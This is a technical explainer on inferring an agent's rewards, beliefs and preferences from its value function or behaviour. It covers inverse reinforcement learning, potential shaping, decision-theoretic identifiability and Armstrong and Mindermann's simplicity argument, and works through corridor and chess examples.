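In five test environments, the Pearson correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.99 for balancing a pole, 0.99 for a hopping robot, 0.92 for landing a spacecraft, 0.86 for a running robot and 0.67 for the video game Pong. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of rewards, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

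The figure for the hopping robot compares total rewards over whole episodes, and totals can match even when the rewards at individual steps differ. In the corridor, an agent that got 1 for picking up the key and nothing for reaching the goal would have the same undiscounted total on every complete walk as it would under the original reward. Even a perfect match of totals would therefore not show whether picking up the key is an end in itself or only a means of reaching the goal.

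Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the correlation unchanged, but it can change what an agent should do. If the recovered rewards in the corridor were all 0.2 too high until the walk ended, their correlation with the true rewards would still be 1. But waiting at Key forever would then be worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while walking on would be worth only 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28.

In practice, IQ-Learn also replaces the average over next states with the one next state the agent reached. With the faulty lock (and ordinary values instead of soft ones), this gives 0.45 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.45 when the door opens and 0.45 − 0 = 0.45 when it jams. The average is 0, as it should be. But the individual rewards are those of an agent that dislikes open doors and likes jams, which is a milder version of the table's last row. Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that their recovered rewards depend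 on the dynamics, so users can't simply reuse them in another environment.

### Newer work on trained critics

A critic is a value function that a learner trains alongside its policy to guide the policy's training. In *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, Li, Huang and Su (2025) calculate rewards from a critic. Their system learns the critic and a model of the dynamics from expert demonstrations and its own practice, without being given any rewards. To plan, it needs rewards for the future steps it predicts, which it calculates by applying the inverted Bellman equation to the critic. On four simulated robots, these calculated rewards matched the true rewards better than IQ-Learn's did.

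| Task | Correlation, IQ-Learn | Correlation, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Cheetah | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Walker | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Quadruped | 0.88 | 0.93 |

In the cheetah task, the recovered rewards were most scattered where the true reward was high, which is where an observer would most want them to be accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the scatter comes partly from ambiguity rather than noise, since many different rewards would make the expert's behavior optimal and their training favors one that spreads reward evenly.

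In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a model to imitate the expert, then use it to work out how the Q-value changes with the action. This leaves one number per state undetermined, because adding the same amount to all of a state's Q-values doesn't affect the choice of action. It does, however, change the calculated reward. If 5 were added to both Q-values at Key, the inverted equation would give a reward of 5 for walking on from Key and −4.5 for walking on from Start.

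Chen and colleagues determine the missing number by keeping the implied rewards small and setting the value of final states to 0. When they left this step out, performance fell across their tasks. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes another solution, which requires the observer to already know the reward for one action in every state. Either way, the missing number comes from an assumption about the reward, not from the expert's choices.

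The rewards that Chen and colleagues recovered had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards across six tasks, compared with 0.53 for IQ-Learn. A correlation of 0.53 means a straight-line fit accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the true reward. These comparisons used individual state-action samples rather than episode totals, which may partly explain why IQ-Learn did so much worse here than in its original tests.

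In all of these experiments, the researchers had the true reward to check against. They had also trained the critics on demonstrations for this purpose, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a critic that another developer trained for ordinary use.

### Small errors in value, large errors in reward

Learned values are never exact. If every value is within ε of the truth, the first term of the inverted equation can be wrong by up to ε and the second by up to γε. When these errors have opposite signs, the calculated reward can be wrong by up to (1 + γ)ε.

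In the corridor, suppose a network overestimates Key by 0.05 and underestimates Goal by the same amount, so it assigns both a value of 0.95. These are quite good predictions, but the recovered reward for holding the key is 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.095, almost the same as for an agent that really does value holding the key at 0.1.

The problem gets worse when rewards are small and frequent. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99, has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A 1% error in that value is 1, and the recovered reward can be off by as much as 1.99, almost twice the true reward. Large errors in the recovered reward come mainly from value errors that differ between a state and its successors. If the network overestimated every state by 1, nearly all of the error would cancel, and the recovered reward would be off by only 0.01.

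Chance makes the calculation harder when the observer has only recorded steps and no model of the dynamics. With the faulty lock, single steps gave −0.45 and 0.45 even though the values were exact. Averaging many such steps removes this error, but methods that train a network usually minimise squared error, and positive and negative errors don't cancel once they are squared. Kang shows that the average squared error is too large by γ² times the variance of the next state's value, here 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025. Training can reduce this extra term by making the possible next states look more alike than they are. To correct for this, Kang trains a second function to predict the average value of the next state and subtracts the excess.

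Chen and colleagues clip recovered rewards at a threshold to protect training from extreme values. This removes large errors, but it would also shrink a real reward that was rare and very large.

### When a chess program seems to like a position

In chess, for example, if there is no discounting and no reward until the game ends, the inverted equation should return exactly 0 before then. Any other value before then comes from inconsistency in the network.

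Suppose a value head rates a position at 0.62 for White and the position after best play at 0.55, also for White. The formula gives 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07. Read literally, this means White receives a reward of 0.07 just for being in the first position. Or suppose a tic-tac-toe network made the kind of error that Grupen and colleagues found, and gave −0.9 to a position one move before its own victory. The formula would return −0.9 − 1 = −1.9, a penalty for being in that position nearly twice as large as the reward for winning.

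*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a way to measure such gaps in Leela Chess Zero. The test compares the program's evaluations before and after a move in 400,000 positions from a database of games. The program recommends some of these moves, and others are forced, meaning that the player has no other legal move. Forced moves make the cleanest test, because the observer can expect the evaluation to stay the same without knowing the policy.

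We can call the 0.07 a mistake only because we know the rules of chess. Every table of values belongs to exactly one reward, so even a table full of errors is the exact value function of an agent whose reward is the one the formula returns. Checking the recovered reward against the values it came from will therefore always show a perfect fit.

Better information can distinguish a taste from a mistake, as with the corridor's keys. Two agents might both rate the position at 0.62 and choose it over another that they correctly rate at 0.60. One has a taste for the first position, worth 0.07, and the other has overestimated it. If they then look one move further ahead, the mistaken agent finds that the position is worth only 0.55 and switches to the other position. The agent with the taste also finds 0.55, but it adds the 0.07 it gets for being there and stays with its choice.

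## What if the agent's beliefs about the world are unknown?

To calculate a reward from a value function, an observer subtracts the discounted future from each value. But the future to subtract is the one the agent expects, and the agent may be wrong about the world. Suppose the observer has the value table and the discount factor γ but has to guess the agent's beliefs. Write P′(s′|s) for the probability that the agent supposedly gives to s′ coming next. The inverted Bellman equation then gives the reward

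r′(s) = V(s) − γ Σ P′(s′|s) V(s′)

An agent with beliefs P′ and reward r′ would have exactly the value table V. Any set of beliefs can be paired with its own reward in this way, and the table fits all of these pairs equally well.

### Two agents with one value table

The agent in the corridor, here called the traveller, has γ = 0.9 and values the key only because it opens the way to Goal. Another agent, the collector, believes that End comes straight after Key, but it values the key for its own sake. Its reward is 0.9 at Key and 1 at Goal. Goal is therefore worth 1 to the collector, Key is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, and Start is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The traveller has the same three values.

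| What the agent believes | Reward at Start | Reward at Key | Reward at Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start leads to Key and Key to Goal (traveller) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Start leads to Key and Key to End (collector) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Start and Key both lead straight to Goal | −0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| Every state leads straight to End | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The rewards in the last row match those of the earlier agent that ignored the future, because believing there is no future has the same effect on the table as not caring about it.

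Some changes to the corridor, such as letting the traveller and the collector stand still at Key, would make them act differently. They agree about what waiting does, so the difference would come only from their rewards. The traveller would still walk on, but the collector would never leave, because it gets 0.9 for every step it stays, which adds up to 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

Another test is to change the lock so that the key no longer fits, and let both agents learn this. The key's value drops to 0 for the traveller but stays at 0.9 for the collector, which never expected the key to open the door. If picking up the key now carries a penalty of 0.1, only the collector will pick it up.

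Experience could also separate them. When the collector walks on from Key, it reaches Goal. If it learns from this, Key's value rises to 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, while the traveller's values stay the same.

The same ambiguity arises with people. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. If the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely.

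### Bets and state-dependent utility

Decision theorists have tried to work out both beliefs and desires from choices. In the best-known theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, a person chooses between acts, and each act f has a consequence f(s) in every possible state of the world s. If the person's preferences obey Savage's axioms, they rank acts by expected utility:

Σ p(s) u(f(s))

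According to the usual statement of the theorem, the preferences determine the probabilities p uniquely. They also determine the utility function u, except for its unit and zero point.

This result assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the same choices are consistent with different probabilities, as Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D*. Suppose we replace the probabilities p with any others, q, that are above zero in every state, and change the utility of x in state s from u(x) to u(x) × p(s)/q(s). Multiplying by q(s) gives p(s)u(x) again, so every act keeps its expected utility and every choice stays the same. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms do not imply the assumption, so nobody can test it by observing choices.

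*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) illustrates this with exchange rates. Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount, and is indifferent between winning 100 dollars if the government falls and 100 dollars if it survives. She seems to give each outcome a probability of 1/2. But suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if the government falls and half a euro if it survives. Then she is also indifferent between 100 euros if it falls and 50 euros if it survives. If the euro has the same utility in both states, she must think the government has a 1/3 chance of falling, since 1/3 × 100 = 2/3 × 50. Her bets do not show which currency has the same utility in both states, so they do not reveal her probabilities.

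Her choices determine the product of probability and utility in each state, apart from a common unit and added constants. They also determine how she ranks consequences within a state and how the differences in utility between them compare. For this reason, Baccelli argues that choices essentially identify desires but leave beliefs essentially unidentified. But choices between bets don't determine how much she would give to be in one state instead of another.

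An agent's choices don't even show what she considers possible. Someone who ignores every bet on a flood may be certain that there won't be one, or may not care what she gets if there is.

One response is to use a further principle to pick a probability. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler let utility depend on events, accept that many probabilities then fit the same choices, and give an economic argument for selecting one. Another response is to collect more data. The woman could report her beliefs. Or she might be able to influence whether the government falls, and what she would pay to do so depends on how much better one state is for her than the other, which her bets don't reveal. Many theorists have held that choices can reveal beliefs only when people have such influence, but Baccelli argues that choices that depart from expected utility can sometimes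 reveal beliefs without it.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which people rank propositions instead of bets. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of going for a swim with friends. The desirability of the swim is the average desirability of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities, so it depends on the risk of cramp. The desirability of a swim with cramp depends on the risk of drowning. In Bolker's version, every proposition divides further in this way, and none has a desirability independent of beliefs.

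In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz separates out the beliefs by assuming a finite number of complete possible worlds, each with a basic value. These basic values play the role of reward in the Bellman equation, but preferences don't determine them.

Broome states exactly how much freedom remains. Let P be probability and U desirability, and set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0. Then P′ and U′ represent the same preferences as P and U exactly when

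P′ = P(1 + cU) and U′ = aU / (1 + cU)

Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps 1 + cU above zero for every proposition. Changing a only changes the unit of desirability, while changing c alters probabilities and desirabilities together.

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski imagines a walker at a fork in the road who may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table shows the result of transforming Demski's numbers with a = 1 and c = −0.5.

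| Path and world | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

The transformation changes the desirability of going left from 0.25 to 0.29 and of going right from −0.25 to −0.22, so the walker still goes left. Probability times desirability also stays the same in every row. But the transformed beliefs are strange because the chance of being in Right World is now 71% if the walker goes left and 33% if the walker goes right, as if choosing a path were evidence about the world.

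A commenter on Demski's post asked whether the walker's beliefs should rule this out. If the walker thinks that the choice of path gives no evidence about which world is the actual one, then c must be 0 in this example, so one known belief is enough to determine all the other probabilities.

| Theory | What preferences determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Savage, same utility in every state | Probabilities and utilities | Unit and zero point of utility |
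| Savage, utility may depend on the state | Probability × utility, up to a unit and added constants | The split between probability and utility |
| Jeffrey-Bolker | Probability × desirability, up to a unit, if certainty has desirability 0 | The number c, within limits |
| Jeffrey-Bolker, desirability unbounded above and below | Probabilities and desirabilities | Unit and zero point of desirability |

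In the third row, preferences also determine the probability of any proposition with a desirability of 0, because 1 + cU then equals 1. In the last row, c must be 0, since any other value would make some probabilities negative.

Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, explains why preferences determine probabilities less precisely in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory than in Savage's theory with state-independent utility. Savage requires preferences over every combination of states and consequences, including impossible ones, such as a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey and Bolker ask people only about propositions with the probabilities they already have, so the observer has less evidence for inferring those probabilities.

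### Working out beliefs from known goals

If the observer knows the agent's goals, its behavior can reveal its beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about goal-conditioned agents, which receive a description of their goal as input. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed dynamics, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise.

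The agent also has to be competent. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If n is greater than 1 and δ less than 1, an observer can then estimate any transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

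For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that handles goals of 100 steps with δ = 0.1 gives an estimate of the transition's probability that is within 0.075 of the true value. Rare transitions are harder to estimate because the error can be large compared with their probability.

The observer infers the probability by giving the agent either/or goals. Suppose the corridor's lock opens 70% of the time, and End now leads back to Start so that the agent can try again. The observer tells the agent to try the lock ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. Each alternative requires a different first action, so that action shows which one the agent is aiming for. With r = 6, a perfect agent picks "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. With r = 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. Because the agent switches at 7 out of 10, the observer estimates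 the probability as 0.7.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. To choose well, such an agent only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions.

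The theorem concerns the true dynamics, so it can't by itself reveal a mistaken belief like the collector's. But Richens and colleagues add a version in which the agent only has to be nearly optimal according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. A collector that accepted the procedure's goals would always bet against the door opening. The observer would learn that it thinks keys won't open the door, and could then calculate how much it likes keys from the value table. However, the procedure works only on agents that adopt whatever goal the observer gives them, and the collector's goal is built in.

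*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin over every either/or goal would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser.

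The result also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. It only has to get its first choice right, between the two alternatives. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the dynamics at all.

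Cifuentes also finds a simpler set of questions for agents that don't randomise. The observer asks the agent to choose between r openings of the lock in a row and s jams in a row. If the lock opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent prefers three openings to one jam (34% against 30%) but one jam to four openings (30% against 24%). From these two answers alone, the observer can tell that the lock's probability of opening is between 68% and 72%.

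### Learning a reward from someone with false beliefs

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) aim to learn a person's reward from that person's choices between pairs of short recordings of an agent's behavior, without knowing the person's beliefs.

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One recording shows a single step to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows two steps that make more progress towards the treasure. A common model of such choices counts only the reward within each recording, which is −1 for the short one and −2 for the long one, so it predicts that the person will favor the short one. But a sensible person would favor the long one, unless she believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

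Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a recording by the reward so far plus the value that the person expects from its last state onwards:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

(Their rewards can also depend on the action.) They call this score the bootstrapped return. The learner fits r and V as two separate functions, without requiring V to follow from r and the true dynamics. A false belief about the grid's edge can then change V without changing r.

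This avoids the ambiguity of the value table because the recordings show what happened as well as how it ended. Suppose the traveller and the collector compare two equally long recordings that both end at Goal, one passing through Key and the other through an empty room. V(Goal) is the same in both scores and cancels out. The traveller is indifferent, and the collector prefers the recording with the key by 0.9.

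Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works under two conditions. Some reward function must express the person's preferences over endless futures, and she must judge each recording by the future she imagines after it, in which the effects of what the recording shows eventually wear off. The future she imagines can be wrong. If r and V fit all her choices, then the reward function r expresses her real preferences.

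In a test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Each person compared pairs of short random walks and was more likely, but not certain, to choose the higher-scoring one. The learner recovered the same reward from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

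That experiment left out pairs of walks with the same last state to make the task harder. In another, Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's expected values by 2, 4 and 8, and learning became much slower. Large differences in V almost completely determine most choices, so each choice contains little information about r. When all walks ended in the same state, V canceled out and learning was faster, with the greatest improvement where the expected values were largest.

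The simulated people chose exactly as the learner's model assumed, but real people may not. If they ignore what happens after the recording, the method still works, with V equal to 0 everywhere. But they might judge each step by how it compares with the best step they believe is available. Someone who thinks the left edge leads round to the treasure would then fully approve of a robot that walks into the left wall. A learner using the bootstrapped return would put that approval into r, and a robot trained on that r would keep walking into the wall.

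## How much can behaviour alone reveal about what an agent wants?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy for its reward. Even then, many rewards typically fit the same policy, as Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One of them is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy earns the same under that reward, so the observed policy is optimal too.

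Suppose the agent in the corridor can stand still at Key, but the observer sees that it always walks on. Let k be the reward at Key and g the reward at Goal, with γ = 0.9. Walking on is worth k + 0.9g, and waiting for a step first is worth k + 0.9(k + 0.9g). Walking on is at least as good when k ≤ 0.1g, so the observer learns only that inequality. The agent may be indifferent to keys, or it may hate them and pass one only because it is on the only route to the goal. The reward at Start could be any number, since the agent has no choice there.

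Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the general theorem has the same form. Each action the agent passes up in a state gives one linear inequality, and the rewards that fit are exactly those that satisfy every inequality. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the behaviour does not show that the agent's real reward has the widest margin.

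### Potential shaping

Some rewards produce the same best policies in every environment. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole path, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

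Terms in neighbouring brackets cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), provided that Φ is 0 at the end of any run that ends. The agent can't change the state it starts from, so every path gains or loses the same amount. The new Q-function is Q(s,a) − Φ(s), which ranks the actions in each state as before. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, notes that the same subtraction holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

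Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. With a potential, riding away loses as much reward as riding back gains, so circling adds nothing.

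The value function itself can serve as the potential. In chess, with no discounting, a player's added reward for each exchange of moves is then the change in its expected result. Suppose White's expected result rises from 0.1 to 0.3, falls to 0.2, and then White wins, which counts as 1. A player rewarded only for progress gets 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8. The total of 0.9 is the final result minus the starting 0.1, so this player chooses the same moves as one rewarded only for winning, and no record of their games could show which of them treats a good position as an end in itself.

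Watching an agent learn may not reveal what it wants. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function with one that receives only the plain reward but starts with the potential as its initial Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. So an observer can't always tell whether an agent is getting extra reward for progress or started out knowing more.

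### How much each kind of data reveals

Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. If the agent always acts optimally, and the observer sees every action that is tied for best, the observer can choose any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state. A reward R fits if

E[R(s,a,s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)]

with equality for the best actions and strict inequality for the rest. Observing an optimal agent therefore determines neither the value table nor how bad the rejected actions are.

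An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about what it wants, provided the mistakes follow a known pattern. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The traveller values the key only because it opens the way to Goal. At Key, its Q-values are 0.9 for walking on and 0.81 for the other action, so with β = 10 it walks on 71% of the time. From that percentage, the observer can work out that the two Q-values differ by 0.09.

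But the observer still can't determine the Q-values themselves. Suppose another agent, the clock-watcher, gets a reward of −0.09 for waiting at Key and 0 for everything else, including reaching Goal. Its Q-values at Key are 0 for walking on and −0.09 for waiting, so, like the traveller, it walks on 71% of the time. Its reward is the traveller's reward shaped by the traveller's value function.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and the way reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. Even the Q-function doesn't determine that spread. A maximum-entropy policy, where the agent gets a bonus for acting randomly, determines the reward to the same extent as a Boltzmann-rational one.

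Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show what is missing. They consider maximum-entropy agents whose reward depends on the state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The missing 100 numbers are the value table. Any table is compatible with the policy, and each table gives exactly one reward:

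r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ is the size of the bonus for randomness.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state often makes it easier to infer from behaviour. Kang gives the exact condition under which behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant: the only potential that changes the reward equally for all actions in each state is a constant one. The condition fails if, for example, day and night alternate whatever the agent does. The agent may much prefer days, but its choices cannot reveal this.

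People can also supply data by comparing recordings of behavior. The table lists the types of data roughly from most to least revealing. It assumes one fixed environment and a known pattern of mistakes.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behavior of any length | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
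| Q-function | The spread of reward over an action's outcomes |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | That spread, and all shaping |
| Optimal policy | The value table, and how bad the rejected actions are |

Comparisons of whole runs and the Q-function have no fixed order, since each determines something that the other leaves open.

Noisy comparisons also reveal more than perfect ones. If someone prefers one recording to another 73% of the time, and β is 1, the difference in return is 1. A person who never made a mistake would reveal only which recording was better. Knowing that A is preferred to B and B to C doesn't show whether B is preferred to a coin toss between A and C, so a perfect ranking may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on knowing the exact form of the noise, which is a lot to assume about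 a person.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if an engineer only wants a robot to do the same task in the same place, because nearly all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour lead to the same policy. But explaining why the agent acts as it does, or predicting what it will do elsewhere, requires narrowing down the rewards further.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity concerns only the unit and zero point of the reward. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states lead to the same optimal behavior in every environment, so it doesn't matter which one we infer. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same optimal behavior in the observed environment but would lead to different behavior in another.

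"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that an observer who can choose the dynamics freely can remove all the experimental ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. A simple case shows how so few can be enough. Suppose Goal is the best state, with a reward of 1, and End is the worst, with a reward of 0. The observer builds a fork where one path leads to a room with a key and the other leads to Goal with probability p and otherwise to End. The run stops when the agent reaches the room, Goal or End. If the agent takes the path to the key when p is 0.5, the key is worth at least 0.5 to it, so the observer can try 0.75 next. Each fork halves the range of possible values, so ten forks narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

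This requires the observer to have a great deal of control and the agent to understand each new environment and act optimally in it. Amin and Singh show that when only a fixed set of environments is available, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. A reward of zero still fits the agent's behaviour after any number of experiments, so they require a method to find the right reward only for agents that have preferences.

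Cao and colleagues can recover a maximum-entropy agent's reward from its behaviour in just two environments, or in one environment with two discount factors, if the reward is the same in both cases. Subtracting one policy's logarithm from the other's cancels the reward and leaves equations for the two value tables. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknown values. If the actions' effects vary enough, the solution determines the reward up to a constant.

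Changing γ also lets an observer tell the traveller from the clock-watcher. At γ = 0.5, walking on from Key is worth 0.5 to the traveller and waiting is worth 0.25, so with β = 10 it walks on 92% of the time. The clock-watcher still loses 0.09 by waiting and stays at 71%. The observer must know both discount factors, and small errors in the observed frequencies can greatly change the equations' solution.

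Like a second environment, a known deadline can reveal an agent's reward. If the traveller has one step left at Key, it can no longer collect the reward at Goal, so it walks on only half the time. The clock-watcher still walks on 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's changing behavior before a deadline determines its reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time and the actions are varied enough.

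An observer may not need to identify the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 result for data from several environments. If the environments' transition matrices, which give the probabilities of moving between states, are linearly independent, the learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to new environments even if it remains partly ambiguous.

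### When the agent may be irrational

All these theorems assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. But people are often irrational in systematic ways, and nobody knows the full pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a planner, a procedure that takes in a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward fit if together they produce the observed policy.

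Many very different pairs fit the agent that always walks on from Key:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest return | 1 at Goal |
| Picks the action with the lowest return | −1 at Goal |
| Always walks on and ignores the reward | Anything, including 0 |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step of walking on |

The second row describes an agent that wants to avoid the goal but always chooses the worst actions for doing so. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward it is given.

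Further observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. A planner that ignores its reward can contain a list of the agent's actions in each environment, and an agent that minimises −R acts the same way in every environment as one that maximises R.

### The argument about simplicity

Scientists regularly face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. Their argument has five premises:

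1. The simplicity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
2. Any fitting pair yields the policy with one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
3. Short instructions also turn the policy into degenerate pairs, such as a planner that ignores a reward of zero. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
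4. Changing the sign of the reward and making the planner undo the change takes only a short instruction. So a pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
5. A reasonable pair, one that matches human judgments about what people want and where they go wrong, contains much more information than the policy does.

A preference for simplicity therefore favors the degenerate pairs over the reasonable one, and does not distinguish the reasonable pair from its opposite.

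Most of the support for the fifth premise comes from psychology. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must include the size of this bias for each person and each product. Judgments about rationality also vary between cultures and within them, and a person's own judgments can change after hearing an argument. Someone who splits behavior into desires and mistakes therefore has to make many choices that the behavior doesn't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple way to do this for thousands of years without success. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, while the third and fourth premises rest on proofs.

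The fifth premise could be false. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior runs a planner on a reward, much as the brain might. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the policy, but so would the degenerate pairs, and simplicity would not distinguish between them. The problem of the opposite sign doesn't depend on this premise.

### Which measure of simplicity?

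The length of a program depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character, and simplicity would then favor that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the proofs hold for any language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, take only a short program. Someone designing a language to favor the reasonable pair would also need to know already which pair that is.

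Another suggestion is to count running time as well as length. This seems to penalise the planner that picks the highest immediate reward, because it has to work out the policy again for each action it considers, but a planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because picking the highest immediate reward is a very simple planner and zero is the simplest possible reward.

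Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these degenerate pairs, but it would still allow others that are no more reasonable. For example, one could divide the situations into two groups and put all the complexity into the planner in one group and into the reward in the other. The sign change also passes this test, because it hardly changes the complexity of either the planner or the reward.

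### Assumptions about mistakes

People often agree when they judge each other's desires and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. With such assumptions, an observer can get a usable answer about what an agent wants. But the agent's behaviour can't confirm the assumptions, because the pairs of rewards and decision procedures they rule out fit that behaviour equally well.

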